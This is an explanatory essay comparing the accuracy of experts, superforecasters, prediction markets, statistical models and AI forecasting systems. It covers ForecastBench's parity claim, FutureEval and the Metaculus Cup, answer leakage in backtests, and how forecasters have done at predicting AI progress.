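Teams with research experience in the area they were forecasting were more accurate, as were interdisciplinary teams and those that used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data. The study offers some support for the value of specialist knowledge, even though its main result is often taken as evidence against experts. The study did not assign these characteristics at random, so simpler models may have been as much a sign of a sensible team as a cause of its success.

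### How much markets add to simple models

Prediction markets, like experts, are worth comparing with simple statistical models, since running a market costs more than applying a formula. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared markets with polls and such models on thousands of sports events and films. The markets were usually more accurate, but by surprisingly little. In both fields, two or three pieces of information provided nearly all the predictive power. For an American football game, these were which team was at home and how many games each team had won recently.

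In 2026 one of the researchers, Daniel Reeves, used the study to argue that people may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Scott Alexander answered in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Both accept that the markets' errors were about 3% smaller than the models' for sport and 6% smaller for film receipts, but they disagree about whether this is a small gain.

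Alexander points out that the percentages refer to root mean squared error. Most forecasting studies use the Brier score, which averages the squared errors without taking the square root. A 3% cut in root mean squared error is a cut of 1 − 0.97² = 5.9% in mean squared error, and a 6% cut becomes 11.6%. The gains are therefore nearly twice as large on the Brier scale, though still well below the roughly 21% by which the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters beat its ordinary volunteers.

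Alexander's main argument concerns what to compare the gain with. A model that knew each team's record as well as which was at home beat a model that knew only the home team by 0.8 percentage points. The market beat the better model by another 0.4. On this comparison, moving from a formula to a market is worth half as much as finding out how good the teams are. (The 0.4 points and the 3% seem to come from different measures. Someone who always says 50% has a root mean squared error of 50 points, and 0.4 is less than 1% of that.)

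In sport, organisers also work to keep results uncertain. They use salary caps and draft systems to make teams more equal, because few people would watch a league whose results were obvious in advance. Even the best possible forecaster could therefore have only a small lead over a mediocre one. This is a good reason not to apply the 3% figure to wars or elections, where nobody is trying to make the two sides equal.

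The argument is less convincing for films. Receipts vary so widely that the researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale, and a studio might hardly notice a 6% improvement on that scale. If the model is typically wrong by a factor of 3, for example, films predicted to earn $10 million usually earn between $3.3 million and $30 million. Cutting the logarithmic error by 6% reduces the factor to 2.8 and narrows the range to between $3.6 million and $28 million. Alexander again prefers a cruder baseline, which predicts $8.1 million for every film, but any decent forecast looks good compared with that.

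Both are right about their own comparison. For someone deciding whether to pay for a market, the relevant measure is how much it improves on a free formula, and in these two fields it improves little. Neither comparison shows how far the market was from the best possible forecast, so the study only weakly supports Reeves's claim about the limits of prediction. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that forecasts can become far better than those of today's best humans.

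More recent markets have competed directly with professional economists. Klement on Investing's *Can prediction markets predict?* summarises a 2026 study by Diercks, Katz and Wright of Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market:

| What they forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve interest rates | Kalshi about as accurate as a survey of professional forecasters, and better than futures prices |
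| Headline inflation | Kalshi somewhat better than economists' consensus |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | Economists somewhat better |
| Unemployment | Economists somewhat better |

Joachim Klement, who writes the blog, suggests that core inflation and unemployment take more expertise to model. This is a reasonable guess, but the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. Kalshi's clearest advantage is that its prices change every day, while the Survey of Professional Forecasters comes out once a quarter.

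### A million forecasts without an expert panel

Most of these studies cover a few dozen questions. In October 2026, a team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University published a much larger one in the journal PNAS. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), it covers 1,014,122 questions, from ten years of forecasts on Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and the play-money market Manifold. The forecasts covered 12 domains and ranged from a few hours to several years ahead.

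The forecasts were very well calibrated overall. Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the paper's summary, as quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026). Calibration was already good after the first quarter of a contract's life, before most of the relevant news had arrived. Forecasts then became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because discrimination improved.

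A forecaster with no discrimination can still be perfectly calibrated, so one who is well calibrated over a million forecasts may know very little about any particular event.

Good overall calibration can also hide errors in opposite directions. The platforms overestimated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. For example, if 63 of 100 conflict events given a 75% chance happen, and 87 of 100 election events given the same chance happen, then 150 of the 200 events happen, which is 75%.

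The conflict figure is real. In Globes' *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, an interview in the Israeli financial newspaper, Gilead confirms that security events priced at 75% happened only about 63% of the time. At that price, the expected Brier score is

0.63 × (1 − 0.75)² + 0.37 × 0.75² = 0.248

Someone who said 50% every time would get a Brier score of 0.250. Most security forecasts will be at other prices, where the platforms may do much better, but readers have some reason to doubt a "75%" beside a question about war.

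Gilead also says that 80% of the questions concerned sport and economics. That still leaves about 200,000 on other subjects, but the overall result mostly describes fields with plenty of data and frequent, similar events. On war and peace, forecasters were more accurate about bad events than good ones. Gilead suspects wishful thinking, since people want peace even when they have money at stake. Traders may also underestimate how long negotiations take.

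The study had no expert panel, although it is sometimes cited in arguments about experts and crowds. Gilead compared the platforms with random guessing and other benchmarks, and the platforms did better in every comparison. Their traders could have included specialists and even insiders, and a market price that includes secret information is a poor measure of what amateurs can do. Globes reports that in February 2026 prosecutors charged an Israeli reservist and a civilian over suspected use of classified information to bet on Polymarket.

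The researchers became more cautious about what their result means. The abstract of an earlier version, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract concluded only that the platforms gave informative estimates of how likely events were.

### Political scientists, Metaculus and the midterms

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, regularly surveys a panel of academic experts, as well as the public, about threats such as political violence and election interference. According to Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025), 703 political science faculty took part in one 2025 survey. For its July 2026 survey, the group compared the experts' forecasts with those of the Metaculus community and three AI systems.

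The political scientists have tended to be too pessimistic, so Bright Line Watch also publishes an adjusted version of their forecasts. For example, if the experts had given 40% to a set of threats and only 20% of them happened, a new forecast of 40% could be lowered to 20%. In Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America*, which covers its 2025 survey, the adjusted expert forecasts were broadly consistent with those on Metaculus.

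The 2026 results were similar for some events. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that Metaculus and the adjusted experts both gave a low probability that two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede. The AI systems gave this a higher probability. All of them gave an extremely low probability that fraud or foreign interference would block the certification of an election.

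A simple correction can bring the experts encouragingly close to Metaculus. If their main fault is a steady bias, they may be about as good as the Metaculus community at judging which threats are more serious. But Bright Line Watch has compared the forecasts without scoring them against outcomes, so the agreement doesn't show that either group is accurate. The experts may also become less pessimistic over time, and the old correction would then push their forecasts too low.

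The comparison has other limits. The experts answered questions about only six of the events, and Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives different dates for each group:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast (2026) |
|---|---|
| Mantic (AI) | June 16 |
| Preseen (AI) | July 8 and 21 |
| FutureSearch (AI) | July 7–27 |
| Political scientists | By July 27 |
| Metaculus community | August 11 |

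The Metaculus forecasts could therefore reflect eight weeks of news that Mantic's did not, and at least two weeks of news that the experts did not have. Even with matching dates, scores on six unlikely events would barely distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. If one group says 2% and another says 4%, and the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.0016.

Metaculus has tried to improve on this in a related contest, announced in *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*. It sets aside $2,500 of the $10,000 prize for forecasts in place on the dates of Bright Line Watch's surveys. One reader objected that left-wing academics had chosen the threats on the list. The comparison would still be fair on the questions they asked, because everyone answers the same ones. But a list of dramatic threats, most of which won't happen, will favour whichever group is less alarmed.

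### Is there a pattern?

technicalities and colleagues tried to draw general conclusions from the studies available in 2022. They were 99% confident that practised forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. They gave no such verdict for forecasters against experts, because there were too few good studies. IFP's assessment a year later suspected an advantage of "10% or more" for the best forecasters over experts without training in probability. It is not an independent check on the first review, since Yagudin worked on both. Yagudin also helps to lead a group of professional forecasters, although both reviews are more sceptical about forecasters' superiority than their enthusiasts tend to be.

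The 10% figure probably deserves less weight than the accompanying caveat that researchers often fail to control for crowd size, the choice of questions or how often people update their forecasts. The Hypermind result was only 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks.

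The supply of data explains the results for statistical models fairly well. Leech and Yagudin argue that models do best when they have plenty of clean, recent data about a stable quantity that moves along a continuous trend. Models beat the human crowd at forecasting Covid deaths over the next two weeks, which come close to these conditions. The crowd did better on Covid cases, which could change direction when a government changed its rules. In February 2020, nobody had enough data for a good model, so expert judgement was one of the few options.

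Grossmann and colleagues' study fits less well, because the simple rules forecast as accurately as social scientists during a year of upheaval. But many social attitudes change slowly even in such a year, so a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat. Whether a model will work probably depends on how quickly the quantity changes, as well as how much data there is.

Unequal access to information can matter more than skill. From early December 2021, US intelligence warned of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus users did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February, according to IFP, and on February 18 they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. The intelligence agencies had satellite images and intercepted messages, while the volunteers had to decide how far to trust the agencies' public statements. A single case can't show that analysts are better forecasters,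 but it does show that a government should be slow to prefer a public crowd to its own staff when the staff have information the crowd lacks.

There is much less evidence about time horizons. Bosse and colleagues studied forecasts up to four weeks ahead, Recchia and colleagues about eight months, and Grossmann and colleagues a year. These studies also differed in subject, participants and scoring, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from the horizon. Tetlock's nuclear proliferation experts gained their lead over non-experts at 10 and 25 years, which is some evidence that expertise matters more over long periods, but his experts on borders had no lead at any horizon.

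How much forecasters need expertise depends on the subject, especially at the extremes. Leech and Yagudin point out that someone who doesn't understand a question about research mathematics can't answer it sensibly. In politics and public health, an intelligent outsider can understand what experts disagree about after a few hours' reading, and can then borrow their conclusions. Generalists in these fields depend on specialists even when they forecast better than them, because they use experts' published models and statements as evidence.

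Skill may well vary more within each group than between the groups. technicalities and colleagues mention a tournament run at Georgetown University in which a team that included Yagudin had a relative Brier score four times better than an official team of "top forecasters". They also suspect, with only 33% confidence, that an expert who takes some basic training and forecasts regularly can match the best generalists. An organisation with its own specialists could test this cheaply by training them and scoring their forecasts for a year, and could then give more weight to those who do well.

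## AI forecasting systems as a benchmark for people

Since 2023, researchers have also compared people with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can read news on almost any subject and state a probability, so they can answer the same questions as human generalists. *Foresight Arena* (2026) summarises the first results. In 2023, Schoenegger and Park tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on questions from a live tournament and found that it did not significantly beat a constant forecast of 50%. A year later, the combined forecasts of twelve models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people. But that comparison used few questions, as *ForecastBench* points out, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

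By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Which group does slightly better depends largely on who the people are and when they made their forecasts.

### Why tests on past questions leak answers

The quickest way to test a model is to ask it about events that have already happened, giving it only information from before a chosen date. Developers can then score it at once instead of waiting months. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak to the model.

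The choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model can use the date of a 2025 test to infer that the answer is No, because nobody could have confirmed a Yes by then. At least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 had resolved early in this way. Researchers can avoid this problem by using only questions for which they could have confirmed either answer by the test date.

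Researchers who write questions from old news reports have a similar problem, since the news mostly covers things that happened. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the dataset's yes/no questions correctly.

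Search engines leak answers too. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. They limited the results to pages from January through September of that year, but one result mentioned the prize. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned articles about US politics, although the date only became politically important in 2021. Filtering out such pages can introduce a new bias. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a system whose filter uses the known answer to each question, so the outcome can affect which pages the model sees.

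A model may know about events after its official training cutoff. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it correctly said that Presidents Biden and Xi had met on November 15. It may have guessed, since a visit was already under discussion in October. A model's release date is a much safer limit on what it could know than its stated cutoff.

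Live tests avoid all of these problems because nobody knows the answers yet. Their main drawback, besides the wait, is that models tested at different times answer different questions.

### ForecastBench and its human baseline

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, is a live test with new questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated statistics, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual next month. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

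The human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024. The institute gave 39 superforecasters 20 questions each from a set of 200, which produced about eight forecasts per question, and did the same with 500 members of the public, who produced about 49 per question. It then used each group's median:

| Forecaster | Brier score (0-to-1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| Public | 0.121 |
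| Best AI model, shown market prices | 0.122 |
| Best AI model, not shown market prices | 0.136 |

At that point the best AI models were about as good as the public and clearly worse than superforecasters. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that the public median had since dropped from second place to 22nd. Superforecasters still led, with a score of 0.081 against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

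Those two scores are adjusted for difficulty because GPT-4.5 had not answered any of the superforecasters' questions. On market questions, the institute takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the market price gives an event a 60% chance, a forecaster gives it 70%, and it happens. The market's error is 0.16 and hers is 0.09, so her adjusted score is −0.07. On an easier question, the market price is 98%, her forecast is 95%, and the event happens. Her raw score is only 0.0025, but her adjusted score is slightly above zero because the market was more accurate.

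Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model that estimates every forecaster's skill and every question's difficulty together. In effect, it compares new AI models with the superforecasters through older AI models. If superforecasters beat an older AI model by 0.04 in 2024, and a new AI model beats the same older one by 0.03 in 2026, the superforecasters' estimated lead over the new model is 0.01.

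This works only if the old model forecasts as well in 2026 as it did in 2024. If its score has worsened by 0.02 because its knowledge is out of date, the superforecasters' true lead is 0.03. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, the institute therefore stops using models to estimate difficulty once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. That reduces the problem, but the comparison with 2024 then depends on several successive models.

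### The parity finding of July 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then produces the final forecast. On market questions alone, Cassi AI's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters. Another 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covered only dataset questions.

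The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether each system could be as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. "Indistinguishable" therefore covers a fairly wide range of results. Between equally good forecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as Cassi's about 41% of the time, and one at least as large as Google DeepMind's about 14% of the time. The institute said that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

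*AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already reported results indistinguishable from those of superforecasters on ForecastBench. That same year, Metaculus' professional forecasters beat a team of bots by a wide margin.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied a week later in *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its main complaint is that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from July 2024. This is a serious problem, mostly because of the long statistical link between the two sets of questions. People may also have improved since then, especially now that many forecasters use AI for research.

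The institute acknowledged that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It had published no results by early December. Good Judgment had already argued that another one-off round would become less reliable in the same way, and called for a continuous contest instead.

The company also objected that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". "Largely alone" is only half right, because from about halfway through the nine days the superforecasters could see each other's forecasts and reasons and discuss the questions, according to *ForecastBench*. They could not update their forecasts over the following months, although ordinary tournaments allow this, but the AI systems also submit only one set of forecasts per round.

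One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 update made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with the median of a crowd was unfair. Given the crowd-error identity, the superforecasters' median was probably more accurate than a typical superforecaster. The objection applies less to systems like Cassi's, which combine forecasts from several models.

Good Judgment also objected to the questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like judgement because they often concern new, one-off events. But its examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which Good Judgment regards as effectively dataset questions. Good Judgment's own clients tend to ask about emerging risks with little data. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that most of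 the clients' questions need a range of probabilities instead of a yes or no.

There is some evidence that AI systems do worse on less familiar questions. In 2024, models tested on ForecastBench had to estimate the probability of combinations of events, such as a recession and a record stock market in the same year. The best model scored 0.130, worse than the superforecasters' 0.076. The researchers calculated the superforecasters' score by treating the events as independent. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that around late 2025 the institute also found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. These results are old by the standards of the field, and the institute is working on a new test.

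### Does anyone beat the price they were shown?

The last objection was that AI systems might be copying the market. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from about ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices. The model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point.

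Copying a good market produces a good score without any forecasting skill. Dominus' reanalysis, published in August 2026, tried to measure how much the forecasters added. It used 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions and the Brier Index, on which higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own basic models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
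| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price they were shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The basic models got nearly all of their score from the price, and would have scored higher by copying it exactly. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and some used it in their reasoning, but their forecasts added information beyond it. Cassi's apparently did too, which is evidence that it was not only copying the price.

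Dominus then tested 527 entries separately, and 442 of them were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Without the correction, two entries appeared better at the usual threshold, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Luck alone would produce about two such results among the roughly 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market, even if none of them had any real advantage.

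Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The argument is good for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but weaker for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its high score on many of the same questions. Cassi also leads the superforecasters by only 0.005 on the Brier scale, and the human score is based on only 57 resolved questions.

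The test was also slightly harsher than Dominus' description suggests. It compared entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price given in the question (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084), so an entry could improve on the older price and still fail. The general conclusion still holds, because a simpler comparison with the older price put 204 of 273 leaderboard entries at or below the score for copying it.

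*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The information that leading models added to the price stayed close to zero over 25 rounds, while superforecasters added far more in their one round.

The Financial Times made a smaller comparison using interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. According to Good Judgment, an AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Before the cut of September 2025, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% probability, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but the benefit on a single decision is small, since a forecast of 92% scores 0.006 when the event happens and a forecast of 100% scores zero.

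Betting profits could show that an AI system beats the market, but the best-known cases are hard to interpret. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer of Preseen, an AI forecasting start-up, turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. If all prices were fair, a trader's chance of multiplying a stake by 55,000 would be at most 1 in 55,000. Kalshi has so many users that a few could make gains this large by luck, although skill is a natural explanation when the trader builds forecasting systems. The start-up FutureSearch made 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio.

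### FutureEval

Metaculus' FutureEval contests avoid ForecastBench's biggest weakness by recruiting people for each one. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same new questions, and the professionals' forecasts stay hidden.

| | ForecastBench | FutureEval |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasts | Median of about 8 superforecasters | Combined forecast of 10 professionals |
| When people forecast | July 2024 | During each contest |
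| Same questions for people and current AI systems | No | Yes |
| Human forecasts shown to AI systems | Market prices | None |
| AI side | One system at a time | Combined forecast of 10 bots |
| Types of question | Yes/no | Yes/no, multiple choice and numerical |

The professionals could also see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments, which addresses much of Good Judgment's objection about working alone. Bots may still find prediction market prices for similar questions by searching the web, but people can do the same.

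The contests use the two-contestant version of the Peer score, on which zero means a tie and a negative result means that the professionals did better. Metaculus gives the results up to spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds the latest:

| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
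| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from p = 0.935) |

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave a 70% probability to the outcome that occurred, the bots typically gave it about 57%. With a score of −0.26, the bots would have given it 69.8%.

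The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four contests, and their true score could have been −15 throughout. The change between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is about four standard errors, much too large to be luck. The standard deviation of the gap on a single question also fell from 42 points to about 18, so the two teams' forecasts had probably become more alike. Newer models explain some of the improvement, but developers had also got better at building software around them. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which use a single standard prompt. The best of these came second among all the bots in mid-2025 and 18th in spring 2026.

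The change from −1.25 to −0.26 means very little (p = 0.784). The summer estimate is less precise than the spring one, and with that much uncertainty a contest can reliably detect only a lead of about nine points, compared with about five in spring. The professionals may still be slightly ahead, or slightly behind.

In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, although the two teams were nearly level. The teams may have been so close because the professionals had read each other's forecasts. If that made their forecasts more alike, averaging them would have removed less error than averaging the forecasts of ten bots with different designs. By summer, only four professionals beat every bot.

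Metaculus also had to decide which bots to include in the team. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, because the many weak bots made the combined forecast worse. An organisation that picks an AI system without checking its record should not expect it to perform as well as the top ten bots.

The results also varied by question type. In spring, the bots scored −2.5 on yes/no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on numerical ones. These figures give no sign that people have an advantage at forecasting quantities, although Good Judgment had suggested that a yes/no benchmark misses what clients need. There were only nine multiple-choice questions and 27 numerical ones, so the differences could be luck.

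### The Metaculus Cup

AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and bots, in September 2026, the first time an AI system had won. Humans came third and fourth, and another AI system came fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars of computing power and data. It beat systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans had taken the top two places in the spring Cup and Preseen's system had come third.

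The win is impressive, but it provides less evidence about AI and human skill in general than FutureEval does. A Cup has only about 50 questions and hundreds of entrants, so the winner needs luck as well as skill. Suppose 20 entrants are equally good and stand well above the rest, and ten of them are bots. The chance that bots take the top two places is 10/20 × 9/19, or 24%, and humans are just as likely to take both. A team comparison depends much less on one lucky entrant, particularly when the organisers choose the team using other questions.

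Some strategies also improve the chance of winning without improving accuracy. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who thinks a presidential election is a toss-up, picks one candidate, and answers every question about the following year as if that candidate had won. The forecasts will be excellent if that candidate wins and terrible otherwise. There is no evidence that the winning bots did this, but a single result can't rule it out.

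Cup rankings also reward persistence. Entrants earn points for being close to the right answer for a long time, so people who skip questions or start late fall behind. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows how much this can inflate a bot's rank. One of Metaculus' simple bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, in the top 7%. But only 51 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 37th among those, well below the middle.

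The people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. FutureEval's ten professionals were chosen for their track records, and they were still level with ten of the best bots that summer. That result is compatible with a few bots beating a large field of volunteers.

Both contests cover a few months at most. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. On shorter-term questions, people now also have to compete on price and speed. According to the Hindustan Times, a superforecaster panel costs more than $10,000 for some questions and takes a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

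## How experts and superforecasters have done at forecasting AI progress

Forecasters have usually expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The best evidence comes from two Forecasting Research Institute projects, a 2022 tournament and a panel that has answered regular surveys since June 2025. In the tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than experts did. But the tournament's AI questions were so closely related that they provide little evidence about which group forecasts better.

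### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. It had several stages and rewarded participants for good explanations and persuasion as well as for accurate forecasts. Some questions were about the next few years and others about the rest of the century.

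By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and that the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

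Individual forecasters did not beat a "no change" rule or a rule that extended past trends, partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the 169 participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

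### Four questions about AI

AI progress badly surprised the participants. Three of the four questions asked about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts. The fourth question asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

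The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, and the experts' lead on the logarithmic score:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.83 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.24 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.77 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 1.04 |

On the Olympiad question, the lead is

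ln(0.086) − ln(0.023) = −2.45 + 3.77 = 1.32

or 132 points on Metaculus' Peer scale. The short-form Brier scores are 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, which look much more alike. The logarithmic score separates the groups more because it depends on the ratio of their probabilities, and the experts' figure was nearly four times as high. Both groups still thought the outcome very unlikely.

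The four leads add up to 4.17. If the questions were independent, the outcomes would be about 65 times (e^4.17) as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. A reader who began with no preference between the two sets would then be 98% confident in the experts'.

But all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved between 2022 and 2025, so anyone who foresaw that would have done well on every question. With a correlation of 0.9 between the score gaps, the four questions count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent ones. One question with the average lead of 1.04 gives a ratio of only 2.8, which would make the reader 74% confident. This is only a weak reason to lean towards the experts on AI.

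The forecasts about climate technology are another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts had expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They may have understood AI better, or specialists may tend to be optimistic about technologies in their own field.

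### When the status quo is a poor guide

Tetlock's political experts lost accuracy by predicting too much change, and the Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened. Expecting little change and relying on past frequencies work well for questions such as whether a president will lose office by December, but they can lead to large errors when a quantity is rising fast. A panellist quoted in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the best scores on the MATH benchmark as 7% in 2021, 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024. A "no change" forecast made in 2021 would have been 83 percentage points too low by 2024.

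Paid forecasters had already underestimated the start of this rise. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI benchmarks from Hypermind, which ran the disease tournament. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reported the first results. For June 2022, the forecasters expected best scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was under way when these results came out, so its participants could have known that an earlier group's forecasts had been much too low.

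Base rates were not necessarily the problem, because the forecast depends on which base rate is used. A forecaster may have only one or two years of data on how much a benchmark's scores change in a year, but can learn from many earlier benchmarks how long they tend to last. Another of Murphy and colleagues' panellists pointed out that AI systems get close to full marks on most benchmarks within a few years. Someone who started from that base rate would have expected rapid progress on MATH while following the same advice as the superforecasters.

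The format may also have put superforecasters at a disadvantage. In IARPA's tournament they revised their forecasts constantly, which accounted for part of their lead. The 2022 tournament fixed everyone's forecasts up to three years before the outcomes, so nobody could raise a 2.3% forecast when AI systems began to do well at mathematics.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), collects forecasts about AI every month and will run until 2028. Its 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

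Experts and superforecasters mostly agree, and where they differ, the experts usually expect more progress. The public expects less than either. Different types of expert make similar forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons between them, when chance would produce about 20. Economists were therefore not noticeably more sceptical than people who work in the AI industry.

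Few of the panel's questions have reached their deadlines, but events have already overtaken several forecasts:

| Question | Median expert | Superforecasters | Events so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | 31% | Similar | 40.7% |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% | Not given here | At least 33% |
| Longest software task with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
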